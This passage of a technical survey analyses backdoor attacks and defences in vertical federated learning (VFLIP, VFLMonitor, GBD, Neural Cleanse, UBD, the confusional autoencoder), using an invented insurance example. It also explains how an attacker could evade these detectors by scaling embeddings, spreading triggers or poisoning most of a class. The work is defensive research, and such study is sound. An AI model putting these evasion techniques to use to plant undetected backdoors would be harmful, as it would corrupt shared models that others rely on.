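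VFLIP reduced accuracy modestly. Cho and colleagues report average drops of 2.2% to 3.4% relative to the original accuracy, depending on the dataset. In percentage points, the drops were 1.5 to 2.8 with one attacker and 2.6 to 3.9 with three. The paper doesn't measure utility recovery.

### An attacker that knows about VFLIP

VFLIP's autoencoder learns what is normal from embeddings that the attacker partly supplies, so Cho and colleagues designed an attack on the autoencoder itself. In the last epoch, the attacker also puts its trigger on samples outside the target class, each with probability η. The autoencoder then learns that the trigger can accompany other classes, so the trigger produces smaller errors at prediction time.

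Raising η made the attack only slightly more successful against VFLIP, and much less successful when there was no defence, because the top model also learned from those samples that the trigger doesn't reliably indicate the target class. The attacker would lose most of the backdoor's effectiveness before compromising the autoencoder.

This trade-off depends on when the active party collects the reference embeddings. VFLIP collects them during an epoch when the top model is still learning, so any contamination also weakens the backdoor. If the insurer instead collected them after training, to reflect the finished models more accurately, the wearable maker could contaminate them without weakening the backdoor.

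### Comparing the classes that each party suggests

VFLMonitor (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the parties' predictions instead of their embeddings. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the active party finds the k most likely classes for each party separately and uses these lists to detect an attack. The paper's title refers to the threat as one-party hijacking. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues had shown in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022) that a single dishonest party could steer the shared model towards the predictions it wanted.

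Comparing classes is attractive because step counts and blood tests have no common scale, but "low risk" means the same thing whichever data suggested it. The active party only needs to notice that the wearable maker's data suggest grade A while the other parties' data suggest D or E. It doesn't need to predict the details of an embedding.

It is hard to choose k. Suppose there are five risk grades and the insurer treats two lists as inconsistent if they have no grade in common. With k = 1, it raises an alarm whenever two parties' top grades differ, which will often happen with honest data that cover only part of an applicant's health. With k = 3 or more, two lists drawn from five grades always overlap, so no attack can raise an alarm. That leaves k = 2 as a compromise, and a task with more classes would need a different value.

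Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the choice of k strongly affected both the share of triggered samples VFLMonitor caught and the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged. The best value differed between datasets. An insurer can count false alarms on its own customers, but without known examples of the trigger it can't measure how many attacks a given k would miss.

### Looking at how the model responds

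General backdoor detection (GBD) also works at prediction time but relies more on how the model responds to each sample. In *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) expect triggered samples to be closely tied to the target label and the model to respond to them differently from clean samples. They measure these signs with two scores, Class Activation Probability and Class Activation Contribution, which together estimate how likely a sample is to carry a trigger.

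The linear example shows the kind of difference a detector might find. With weights (3, −1), the honest embedding (0.2, 0.2) adds 0.4 to the "low risk" score. The triggered embedding (0.7, −0.3) adds 2.4, even though neither value is unusual by itself. A defender that looks at contributions to the decision can notice this larger contribution without predicting the wearable maker's embedding from the clinic's.

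Yuan and colleagues report that GBD detects triggered samples with high accuracy on both tables and images. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on the Vehicle dataset, GBD lowered the average success rate of nine attacks from 73.68% to 37.61%. VFLMonitor lowered it further but reduced clean accuracy to 62.52%, compared with 81.10% for GBD.

GBD checks for a strong response to one party's embedding, but an honest customer whose step counts are unusually informative can also cause one. The defender therefore still needs to know what a normal response looks like.

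### When the parties' data have little in common

How well a consistency check works depends on how much one party's data reveal about another's. Take a single number in an embedding, scaled so that its standard deviation is 1. If its correlation with a number from another party is r, the best linear prediction leaves an error whose standard deviation is

√(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.9, the usual error is 0.44 standard deviations, so a trigger that shifts the number by one standard deviation moves it by 2.3 times the usual error. With a correlation of 0.5, the same shift is only 1.15 times the usual error. At 0.1, the other party's data hardly help, and the check does little more than test whether the embedding is unusual for the party that sent it.

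The images in most of these experiments are close to the ideal case for a consistency check, because when a photo is cut into four, neighbouring pieces share colours, edges and parts of the same object. Zhao and colleagues object that such splits are artificial. If one party holds step counts and another holds blood tests, their data are connected mainly through a person's general health, and that connection may be loose.

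VFLIP's results with three attackers may reflect this problem. Attacks still succeeded at average rates of 3% to 7% on the image collections, 11% on NUS-WIDE and 17.4% on Bank Marketing. The rates are higher on the last two partly because they have fewer classes, which makes an accidental prediction of the target class more likely. On Bank Marketing, which has two classes and where accuracy was about 91%, ordinary mistakes might account for roughly 9 percentage points, leaving about 8 unexplained.

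The voting rule makes weak relationships between the parties' data a bigger problem. With four parties, all three of the others must vote against an attacker. If one of them holds data almost unrelated to the attacker's, it may never do so unless the trigger is extreme, and VFLIP then has to rely only on rebuilding the embeddings.

### When the reference embeddings contain triggers

Zhao and colleagues argue that VFLIP, VFLMonitor and GBD all depend, openly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings. This criticism applies to VFLIP even though Cho and colleagues deliberately train it on embeddings from a poisoned system, because VFLIP needs the records outside the target class to be mostly free of triggers, and the insurer can't verify that they are.

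Even triggers inside the target class make detection harder. Suppose half of the target class carries a trigger of length T, and all other errors are negligible. The autoencoder has no way to distinguish target-class records with the trigger from those without it, so it might output the midpoint between the two and be wrong by T/2 on every target-class record. With ten equally large classes and ρ = 2, the threshold is 0.35T. With two classes, it is 0.75T, because these errors affect half of the data.

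A triggered sample from another class has an error of T, which exceeds the threshold either way. But the attacker has much less to hide when there are only two classes, as in many of the decisions companies would want a vertical system for, such as whether to approve a loan.

An attacker may also avoid creating an obvious trigger. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker that trains honestly and tampers only at prediction time. The attacker uses a surrogate top model to find one small change to its data and another to its bottom model that mislead the real top model while keeping the embeddings close to honest ones. This isn't a backdoor attack, because it aims to cause wrong predictions in general, but a backdoor attacker could also try to keep its embeddings close to honest ones.

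In a test with equal numbers of honest and tampered samples, VFLIP caught only about a third of the tampered ones, and nearly half of the samples it flagged were honest, which is close to random guessing. The test had only two parties, which puts VFLIP at a disadvantage, and the attacker had a surrogate model trained with 10% of the labels.

### When one party knows something the others don't

An honest party can also look inconsistent. For example, a clinic's tests may reveal a serious heart condition in an applicant who walks a lot and buys healthy food. The wearable maker's and retailer's embeddings suggest low risk, so the clinic's embedding looks wrong. If VFLIP flags it, the autoencoder replaces it with the embedding of someone as healthy as the applicant appears to be, and the insurer loses the information it recruited the clinic to provide.

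Cross-party checks therefore have a drawback that may not show up in average accuracy. Companies gain most from a vertical system when each contributes something the others lack, but those contributions are the hardest to predict from the other parties' embeddings. VFLIP gives each party's embedding one vote, regardless of how much it reveals about the applicant. If one company supplies most of the useful information, several poorly informed partners can outvote it.

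A party with few features can still have a large influence on the prediction. Qiu and colleagues combined hijacking with data poisoning, and one attacker with only 10% of the features reached a success rate close to 90% on a two-class task. A defender that monitors only its most important partners could miss such an attack, but one that distrusts every influential embedding would penalise honest partners with valuable data.

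Huang and colleagues propose VeFIA, a check that doesn't depend on agreement between parties. The passive party uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of its computer that it can't tamper with, to rerun a random selection of its predictions. The active party compares the results with the embeddings it originally received. If the passive party has tampered with more than 5.4% of its predictions, VeFIA detects this with a probability of 99.99%.

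Reaching that level of certainty takes about 166 independent random checks. The same number of checks would have about a 15% chance of catching an attacker that favours only one applicant in a thousand. VeFIA also verifies that the passive party uses its registered data and a bottom model that passed a performance test. This should catch a trigger that the wearable maker adds to an embedding after computing it, but a backdoored bottom model could pass the test, and a trigger already in the registered data would look legitimate.

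## Reverse-engineering triggers and comparing them across classes

The insurer could examine its finished model once instead of checking every application. It would work out what the trigger looks like and retrain the top model to ignore it. It doesn't know which class the attacker is targeting, so it has to construct a candidate trigger for every class and compare them.

### The smallest change that leads to each class

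*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) proposed this approach for image classifiers trained by someone else. Making a classifier label every traffic sign as a stop sign normally takes a large alteration to the images, but if the classifier has a backdoor for that label, an alteration no larger than the trigger is enough.

The defender writes an altered image as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where x is the original image, Δ is a pattern of colours, and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A pixel stays the same where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. For each class t, the defender then solves

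minimise over m and Δ: mean of L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|

f is the classifier, L is the loss, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels altered. The first term favours alterations that move clean images into class t, and the second favours small ones. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the alteration moves more than 99% of the images.

To find an abnormally small alteration, the defender uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). This is the median distance of the sizes from their own median, and one extreme value barely affects it. Each class gets an anomaly index:

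index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class is a likely target if its index is above 2 and its trigger size is below the median.

Here are invented sizes for the insurer's five risk grades:

| Grade | Size of smallest change | Distance from the median (46) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
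| A | 12 | 34 | 3.8 |
| B | 40 | 6 | 0.7 |
| C | 46 | 0 | 0.0 |
| D | 50 | 4 | 0.4 |
| E | 58 | 12 | 1.3 |

The MAD is 6, so the denominator is about 8.9 and only grade A stands out. But if A's size were 30, its index would be 1.8 and the insurer would miss the backdoor, even though A would still have the smallest size. A second backdoor can also hide the first. If A and B had sizes of 12 and 14, the MAD would double and their indices would be 1.9 and 1.8. With only two classes, as in loan approval, the two sizes are equally far from their median, so both indices are always 0.67 and the test never flags either class.

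All six of Wang and colleagues' backdoored models had an index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. But they found similar limits in practice. On a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, the method missed square triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. It also became unreliable when more than eight classes had backdoors.

The defender can use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model. Wang and colleagues retrained each model briefly on a sample of training images, adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them and keeping the correct labels. This reduced the real trigger's success rate from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Retraining on clean images alone left the rate above 93% in four models but reduced it to 10.91% and 0% in the other two, whose backdoors relied on particular neurons.

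A reconstructed trigger can differ a lot from the real one. In one face-recognition model, pruning cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who could test only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the pruning had worked.

### Searching over embeddings

The insurer can search only for a change to the joined embeddings, not to the step counts behind them. Pixels all have the same fixed range, but the numbers in an embedding have no natural limits and no shared scale. If one number ranges from −1 to 1 and another from −100 to 100, a change of 5 is more than the first number's entire range but only a small fraction of the second's.

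An attacker could exploit this by scaling up its embeddings. Suppose the smallest change that moves a prediction into grade A is a trigger of size 12 in the wearable maker's embedding, while the smallest changes for the other grades are in the clinic's embedding. If the wearable maker multiplies its embeddings by four from the start of training, the top model can learn weights a quarter as large and make the same predictions. The trigger then has size 48 and no longer stands out from the changes for the other grades. Dividing every number in the embeddings by its standard deviation would prevent this, but the search could still settle on values that no honest party would send.

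Naseri and colleagues considered Neural Cleanse as a defence against their BadVFL attack and concluded that it wouldn't work. They argue that the method becomes less sensitive because the active party can apply it only to low-dimensional embeddings, not to the images that contain the trigger. They report attack success rates for noise and outlier removal, but not for Neural Cleanse. They also describe the active party testing the model on data that contain the attacker's trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. Their conclusion is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that a search for the smallest change never flagged VILLAIN's target class.

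Having fewer dimensions makes the search easier, so it doesn't obviously explain the problem. A more likely explanation is that the bottom models have already largely separated the classes, so a small change to an embedding may be enough to reach any class. The target class would then stand out less. Wang and colleagues observed something similar with images, where the largest trigger they could detect depended on how much change the clean classes required.

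The comparison fails completely in the earlier linear example. A high-risk applicant had a score of −1, and a score of 0 is the boundary between high and low risk. Before the attack, with weights (1, 1), the smallest change that reached the boundary was 1.0 in either number. After it, with weights (3, −1), a change of 0.33 in the first number is enough, so the backdoor has made "low risk" easier to reach. But a low-risk customer with a score of +1 also needs a change of only 0.33, in the opposite direction, to reach "high risk". Both changes have shrunk equally, so comparing their sizes doesn't reveal the backdoor. The search also returns (0.33, 0), which isn't much like the real trigger, (0.5, −0.5). Top models with hidden layers and more classes needn't be this symmetrical.

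### Triggers that aren't the smallest change

An attacker can also make its trigger look larger by spreading it over many numbers. Suppose training has added a × E to the weights of a linear top model, where E is the trigger and a is a positive number. The trigger then raises the target score by a times its squared length. If the defender measures size as the sum of the absolute changes, the cheapest way to raise the score by an amount G is to change only the position where the trigger is largest:

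smallest size = G / (a × largest |E_i|)

For a trigger of length 1 in a single position, the smallest size is G/a. If the attacker spreads the same length evenly over 64 positions, each contains 1/8 and the smallest size the search finds rises to 8G/a, even though the trigger is just as effective.

A bottom model can turn a small patch of pixels into a change across much of the embedding, so triggers in the raw data may spread out without any effort by the attacker. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues describe a related problem in ordinary image models. Methods that limit the trigger's size in the input assume a fixed pattern, so they miss triggers such as a change in image style.

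The trigger in Naseri's BadVFL only has to work on one source class, so a search for a change that moves every class into the target may find nothing unusual. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which worked when they planted a backdoor for one pair of handwritten digits. This takes 20 searches for five risk grades, or 90 for ten classes.

However, the attacker may be able to choose two classes that are already close. When Naseri's attacker chose dog and cat, the two CIFAR-10 classes with the most similar embeddings, its success rate was 89%, compared with 85% for a random pair. A small change that switches the prediction from dog to cat is weak evidence of a backdoor, because those classes are hard for the model to tell apart anyway.

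### BTI-DBF

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, try to separate the features that a model uses for honest classification from those that the backdoor uses. Their method is known as BTI-DBF. As *BAN* (2024) explains, it first learns a mask m over the network's internal features g(x):

minimise over m: L(f(g(x) ⊗ m), y) − L(f(g(x) ⊗ (1 − m)), y)

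Here f is the last part of the network and y is the true label. The features that the mask keeps should predict the label well, and the rest should predict it badly. BTI-DBF then searches for a trigger that barely changes the kept features but greatly changes the others. The defender can fine-tune the model on samples that combine this trigger with the correct labels, or remove the trigger from inputs at prediction time.

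According to *BAN*, the method is weak because nothing limits the mask. If the mask fills up with ones, it keeps every feature, so the kept features predict well and the empty remainder predicts badly. The objective is then close to its minimum even though the mask hasn't separated anything. *REFINE* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF recovered a small patch trigger but not one blended into the whole image.

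In a vertical system, the insurer would have to place BTI-DBF's trigger generator after the bottom models and couldn't fine-tune those models. This puts BTI-DBF at some disadvantage in the tests below.

### Reading the trigger from the training data

Chen, Xiang and colleagues take a more direct approach in Universal Backdoor Defense (UBD), presented at the IJCAI conference in August 2025. To plant a backdoor like VILLAIN's, an attacker has to send embeddings that contain the trigger. The insurer can store every embedding it receives during training, so it may already have hundreds of copies of the trigger. UBD tries to find the embeddings that contain it and measure how they differ from clean ones.

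After training, the insurer does the following for each class:

1. It keeps the training samples that have that label and that the model also assigns to that class.
2. It splits their joined embeddings into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
3. It treats the smaller cluster as poisoned and calculates a candidate trigger:

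   δ̂ = mean of the smaller cluster − mean of the clean reference samples in that class

4. It adds δ̂ to clean reference samples from all the other classes and records how many the model now assigns to the class it is testing.

The class with the highest success rate in the last step is the suspected target.

For instance, suppose clean low-risk customers have an average wearable embedding of (0.6, 0.6), and those with the trigger have an average of (1.1, 0.1). If k-means separates them correctly, the difference is (0.5, −0.5), which is the trigger. Adding it to the high-risk applicant at (0.2, 0.2) raises the chance of "low risk" from 27% to 73%, which counts as a success in the test. The high-risk class contains no trigger, but k-means still splits it into two groups. The difference between them might be a harmless (−0.1, −0.1), which changes the score by only 0.2.

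UBD doesn't need to search for a trigger or compare sizes, so it can recover a trigger spread over 64 numbers as easily as one in a single position. But k-means relies on distances, so if the clinic's numbers are much larger than the wearable maker's, the two clusters may reflect differences in health instead of the presence of a trigger. Standardising the embeddings, or clustering each party's separately, would reduce this problem.

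### Retraining the top model

Having found a suspected target class S and a candidate trigger, the insurer fine-tunes its top model on the clean reference samples. The loss has four parts, which Chen and colleagues weight 1, 0.1, 1 and 1:

- the ordinary cross-entropy loss on clean embeddings;
- −log(1 − p_S), where p_S is the probability of the suspected class after adding δ̂;
- −log p_y − log(1 − p_q), where p_y is the probability of the true class after adding δ̂, and p_q is the highest probability of any wrong class;
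- a penalty for moving away from the averages and variances that the top model's batch normalisation layers recorded during training.

For the high-risk applicant with the trigger, the model initially gives "low risk" 73% and "high risk" 27%. The second part of the loss is then 1.31 and the third is 2.62. If retraining raises "high risk" to 95%, they fall to 0.05 and 0.10. The third part is meant directly to recover utility, since it falls as the model gives the correct answer on a triggered sample a higher probability. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the model classifies triggered samples correctly, only how often it still assigns them to the target class.

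### Results against VILLAIN and the replacement attack

The experiments had two parties, and the defender's clean reference data came from a random 5% of the training set. Chen and colleagues tested VILLAIN and the replacement attack, and ran each combination five times. The middle four columns of the table give average attack success rates. The last column gives the AUC for how well UBD separated poisoned from clean samples. This is the average of the share of poisoned samples that UBD caught and the share of clean samples that it left alone, so 50% is no better than chance.

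| Dataset and attack | No defence | DP-SGD | BTI-DBF | UBD | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, replacement | 94.10% | 16.76% | 40.76% | 1.71% | 89.93% |
| CIFAR-10, VILLAIN | 99.82% | 22.60% | 17.85% | 1.35% | 100% |
| NUS-WIDE, replacement | 95.88% | 2.75% | 40.59% | 4.90% | 61.94% |
| NUS-WIDE, VILLAIN | 99.99% | 99.99% | 22.10% | 2.22% | 100% |
| CINIC-10, replacement | 88.20% | 47.53% | 17.76% | 10.84% | 60.26% |
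| CINIC-10, VILLAIN | 99.93% | 99.95% | 41.22% | 5.74% | 54.31% |
| Imagenette, replacement | 93.85% | 87.18% | 17.76% | 0.00% | 94.72% |
| Imagenette, VILLAIN | 99.98% | 99.82% | 41.22% | 0.00% | 100% |

UBD had the lowest attack success rate in seven of the eight rows. In the other, DP-SGD had a lower rate but cut clean accuracy from 87.10% to 73.93%, while UBD cut it only to 84.19%. UBD's largest loss of accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points, on CINIC-10 with VILLAIN. On CIFAR-10 with VILLAIN, UBD reduced accuracy from 82.50% to 82.46%, whereas BTI-DBF reduced it to 75.77%.

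The comparison with BTI-DBF is not fully reliable. BTI-DBF's results for CINIC-10 and Imagenette are identical to two decimal places, including clean accuracy and the spread between runs, so one set is probably a copying error. Its performance also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 15.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 against VILLAIN, compared with 0.21 for UBD.

The zeros for Imagenette are suspiciously good too. The defended model misclassified about 28% of clean images in the VILLAIN test, so ordinary errors alone should put about 3% of images from other classes in the target class. A rate of exactly zero suggests the model has learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class, perhaps because of the second part of the loss. This would stop the wearable maker from favouring an applicant, but the maker might be able to use the same trigger to get a low-risk applicant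 rejected.

UBD's success against the replacement attack is surprising because the attack disguises triggered records in the bottom model, and UBD, like FILTER, changes only the top model. Chen and colleagues expect poisoned embeddings to retain some features of their original class. The CIFAR-10 results support this, with UBD catching 89.33% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagging 9.48% of the clean ones.

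It's harder to explain how the label check in the first step helps against this attack. A poisoned record that the insurer has labelled "high risk" but the model classes as "low risk" would fail the check for both classes. Without the check, the AUC was slightly higher on CIFAR-10 (91.96%) and Imagenette (96.91%), but it fell to 49.00% on NUS-WIDE. Chen and colleagues suggest that the check works less well when the model's ordinary accuracy is low.

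### How the attack failed when detection was near chance

The strangest result is for VILLAIN on CINIC-10, where UBD put 53.10% of the poisoned samples in the suspicious cluster, but also 44.49% of the clean ones. That is barely better than chance, yet the attack success rate still fell from 99.93% to 5.74%. UBD also worked against the replacement attack on NUS-WIDE and CINIC-10 with an AUC of only about 60%.

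One possible explanation is that UBD doesn't need an accurate split, because it compares the suspicious cluster with separate clean data. If a share q of the cluster contains a fixed trigger E, the candidate is

δ̂ = qE + the cluster's natural difference from the class average

Chen and colleagues set VILLAIN's poisoning rate at 5%. If that means 5% of all training samples, as in Bai and colleagues' work, it could be half of the target class in a ten-class dataset. About 54% of the suspicious cluster would then be poisoned, and δ̂ would contain about 54% of the trigger. Even a random selection from the class would recover half of it. In a linear top model, removing the response to half the trigger also removes the response to the whole trigger, because the two are proportional. But if the attacker had poisoned only 10% of the class, the same quality of detection would recover just 12% of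 the trigger, and natural differences between customers could easily obscure it.

Another possibility is that retraining accounts for most of the defence's success, whatever trigger the insurer uses. Chen and colleagues find that adding the batch normalisation penalty helps considerably, but they don't test retraining with no trigger or with a random vector in place of δ̂. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, retraining on clean images alone removed some backdoors and left others almost intact, which suggests that the effect of retraining without a trigger could vary. The UBD paper also doesn't report how often the method identified the correct target class, so readers can't tell how much the method's success depended on detection.

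The defence may also have failed in some runs despite the low average attack success rate. For VILLAIN on CINIC-10, the standard deviation was 11.08 percentage points, about twice the average. Since a success rate can't be negative, four of the five runs might have been near zero and one above 25%. An insurer trains its model only once, so it might get a run in which the defence fails.

### When the poisoned samples aren't the smaller cluster

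UBD assumes that attackers know few labels and therefore poison only a minority of the target class. If the wearable maker poisons 60% of the low-risk records, a perfect split makes the clean records the smaller cluster. Their average is close to that of the clean reference samples, so δ̂ is close to zero and the target class appears innocent. This takes far fewer poisoned records if the target class is rare. If only 4% of customers have grade A, an attacker that can identify most of them needs to poison little more than 2% of the data. Calculating a candidate from each cluster and keeping the more successful one would guard against this with little extra computation.

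A very small number of poisoned samples causes the opposite problem, because k-means may find a more obvious way to divide the class. Suppose a share ε of the class has a trigger of length T, and honest embeddings follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ in their widest direction. Separating the poisoned samples removes ε(1 − ε)T² of the variance within clusters. Cutting the honest data down the middle removes about 0.64σ². K-means tries to remove as much as possible, so it favours the poisoned group only if

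T > 0.8σ / √(ε(1 − ε))

The trigger therefore has to be longer than about 1.6σ when 50% of the class is poisoned, 2.7σ when 10% is, and 8σ when 1% is. Chen and colleagues report that UBD still worked on CINIC-10 with a poisoning rate of 1%, but that its results against VILLAIN varied between runs. They argue that attackers who infer labels can usually find many samples to poison. Even if they can, they could choose to poison only a few.

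Lee and colleagues describe a more deliberate way to make poisoned embeddings harder to separate from ordinary embeddings of the target class. The attackers strengthen the trigger so that it moves the poisoned embeddings closer to the ordinary ones.

### When the trigger isn't a constant shift

Subtracting one average from another recovers VILLAIN's trigger because VILLAIN adds nearly the same pattern every time. A trigger in the raw data can shift each embedding differently because its effect depends on the rest of the person's data. In an extreme case, it might move half of the poisoned embeddings by (0.5, −0.5) and the other half by (−0.5, 0.5), so the average shift would be zero.

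Naseri's BadVFL would probably send the calculation in the wrong direction. That attack moves some target-class samples towards triggered samples of the source class. If the clean averages of the source and target classes are μ_s and μ_t, the poisoned samples lie near μ_s + E, and UBD calculates

δ̂ = μ_s + E − μ_t

Adding this to a source-class sample gives a point near 2μ_s + E − μ_t. The real trigger would move the sample to μ_s + E, so UBD's point is off by the full distance between the two class means, in the direction away from the target class. The test might then miss the backdoor even if k-means found every poisoned sample. Chen and colleagues didn't test this attack.

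The triggerless attack of Liu, Lou and colleagues leaves no poisoned cluster, so any cluster UBD found would be a natural subgroup. Training the top model to ignore that subgroup's features could make its predictions on clean data less accurate.

### Clean reference data and a single target class

Random contamination of the reference samples would do little harm to the candidate trigger. If a tenth of the low-risk reference samples contained the trigger, the reference average would move by 0.1E and δ̂ would still contain 0.9E. But if all of them contained it, the subtraction would remove the trigger completely. Contaminated samples could also undermine the retraining, because the ordinary loss would keep training the model to link the trigger to "low risk".

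On CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set is 2,500 images, or about 250 per class. An insurer with few customers in a grade would have far fewer embeddings to average. It would also have to collect the reference embeddings without letting the wearable maker work out which records it was using, since the maker could otherwise choose which to poison.

UBD also flags exactly one class. Zhao and colleagues object that it is incompatible with attacks on several classes, because it retrains the top model against only one of them. In their later tests on the Vehicle dataset, UBD lowered the average attack success rate by less than two percentage points. The insurer could repeat the process after each repair. Wang and colleagues did this with nine triggers for a single traffic-sign class and needed three rounds to bring every trigger's success rate below 5%, but Chen and colleagues don't test repeated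 rounds.

UBD also has no threshold for deciding that there was no attack. Suppose the wearable maker is honest and the smaller cluster of low-risk customers consists of keen runners. The candidate trigger is then a large increase in activity, and adding it to other customers' records may well make them look low risk. UBD would label "low risk" as the target class and train the model to ignore exercise. Neural Cleanse can at least find that no class stands out. Chen and colleagues don't report how UBD affects a model without a backdoor, although most insurers would presumably be using it on such a model.

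## Hiding the labels with a confusional autoencoder

Most backdoor attacks depend on the wearable maker knowing which customers are low risk. Filtering and trigger reverse-engineering deal with the poison afterwards, without stopping the wearable maker from getting that information. The insurer could instead interfere with label inference by training the model on disguised labels that only it can translate back. The gradients it returns would then point to the wrong classes, but its final predictions would still be correct.

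Liu, Zou and colleagues proposed this defence, the confusional autoencoder (CoAE), in the same 2021 paper as their gradient-inversion and replacement attacks. Later papers often shorten the name to CAE and cite the 2022 journal version, which lists Zou as first author.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The defence consists of two small networks, which the insurer trains before the joint training starts. The encoder turns a true label y, a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, into a disguised label ỹ, which spreads the probability over several classes. The decoder turns ỹ into ŷ, an estimate of the original label. The insurer needs no customer data to train them, because it can generate as many random labels as it likes. For C classes, each network has a hidden layer of (6C)² units, or 324 for three classes and 3,600 for ten.

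The insurer trains both networks to minimise

L = CE(y, ŷ) − λ₁ CE(y, ỹ) − λ₂ Entropy(ỹ)

CE is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the second vector gives to the true class.

- CE(y, ŷ) is small when the decoder recovers the true label. Without this term, the insurer might be unable to translate its predictions back.
- CE(y, ỹ) is large when the disguised label gives the true class a low probability. The minus sign means that training moves the disguised label away from the true one.
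- Entropy(ỹ), which equals −Σ ỹ_j ln ỹ_j, is large when the disguised label divides its probability evenly among the classes. This is the "confusion" in the name, and λ₂ sets its strength.

The first and third terms conflict. If the encoder spread every label perfectly evenly, all the disguised labels would be identical and the decoder couldn't tell them apart.

### One customer's label in training and prediction

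Suppose the insurer has three risk classes and its encoder has learned these disguised labels:

| True class | "Low" | "Medium" | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

For a low-risk customer, CE(y, ỹ) is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The entropy is 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes. If the decoder gives "low" a probability of 95%, CE(y, ŷ) is only 0.05.

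During joint training, the insurer compares the model's output with the disguised label. In a system without a top network, the gradient on the total score for class j is then

∂L/∂h_j = S_j − ỹ_j

where L is now the loss of the joint model and S_j is the probability it gives to class j. For the earlier customer with probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, the disguise changes the gradient as follows:

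| Label used for a low-risk customer | Gradient on "low" | Gradient on "medium" | Gradient on "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | −0.341 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| Disguised label | 0.559 | −0.258 | −0.301 |

A wearable maker looking for the minus sign now finds two, and neither is on the true class.

By the end of training, the model might give a low-risk applicant the probabilities (0.12, 0.48, 0.40). Read directly, these would mean "medium", but the decoder, which the wearable maker doesn't have, turns them back into "low".

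The disguise can make predictions less accurate because it brings the labels of different classes closer together. The true labels of any two classes are 1.41 apart, whereas the disguised labels in this example are 0.51 apart. A smaller error in the model's output can therefore make the decoder choose the wrong class.

### Why swapping the labels isn't enough

With λ₂ = 0, the loss does not reward the encoder for spreading the probability across classes, so it can swap the classes instead. It might turn "low" into "medium", "medium" into "high" and "high" into "low". An attacker that reads labels from the gradients would then get every customer wrong, but it would make the same mistake for all low-risk customers. If it knew the true label of one of them, it could identify the rest.

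The replacement attack, which trains the attacker's bottom model on the gradient of a known target-class sample, doesn't need that step. The wearable maker would copy a low-risk customer's gradient onto a triggered record, and its network would learn to give triggered data a high "medium" score. At prediction time, the insurer's decoder would turn "medium" into "low". The attack would work without the wearable maker knowing that the insurer had swapped the labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that the backdoor still succeeds when λ₂ = 0, and give the same reason.

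They also ran gradient inversion against both versions on CIFAR-10. Without the entropy term, the attack assigned most samples of a class to the same few wrong classes, so an attacker could still tell which samples belonged together. With the term included (λ₂ = 1), the attack spread the samples of a class over many classes.

The encoder still gives every sample in a class the same disguised label. The recovered labels probably vary because the attack picks one class per sample, and small errors determine which of several likely classes it picks. An attacker that expected disguised labels could keep the whole vector and look for samples with similar vectors.

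### Results against label inference

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with the active party holding half of each image and the attacker holding the other half. Each cell below shows the attacker's label accuracy, then the shared model's accuracy.

| Defence | Direct inference | Gradient inversion | Passive model completion, 40 labels | Active model completion, 40 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
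| None | 100% / 83.1% | 89.3% / 81.5% | 69.8% / 81.1% | 74.1% / 80.8% |
| CoAE, λ₂ = 1 | 0.0% / 80.5% | 24.7% / 80.3% | 64.2% / 79.7% | 72.1% / 80.0% |
| CoAE, λ₂ = 0 | 0.1% / 82.8% | 29.7% / 80.4% | 64.8% / 80.4% | 71.7% / 81.0% |
| Gradient noise | 49.1% / 83.2% | 14.4% / 46.9% | 30.6% / 51.7% | 53.1% / 61.8% |
| Gradient sparsification | 0.6% / 10.0% | 87.4% / 18.2% | 37.0% / 54.3% | 53.7% / 57.4% |
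| Discretised gradients | 94.0% / 74.7% | 89.0% / 71.1% | 25.2% / 67.1% | 23.1% / 66.0% |
| CoAE, λ₂ = 0.5, with discretised gradients | 0.0% / 81.0% | 6.0% / 74.3% | 31.7% / 79.3% | 64.0% / 77.5% |

CoAE eliminated direct label inference and made gradient inversion much less accurate, while lowering model accuracy by less than three percentage points. But an attacker's label accuracy is a poor measure of how much the defence hides. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so an attacker with zero accuracy can rule out a class for every sample. The version with λ₂ = 0 also reduced the accuracy of direct inference to almost zero, even though the backdoor still works against it.

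CoAE barely affected model completion, in which the attacker fine-tunes its bottom model on a few labelled samples. The disguised labels differ from class to class, so the bottom model still learns to separate the classes, and the attacker can use the labelled samples to identify each one. When the attacker knew only 10 labels, CoAE reduced the passive attack's accuracy from 61.8% to between 60.5% and 61.6%. Liu, Zou and their co-authors state that they did not design the defence to stop attackers with prior label knowledge.

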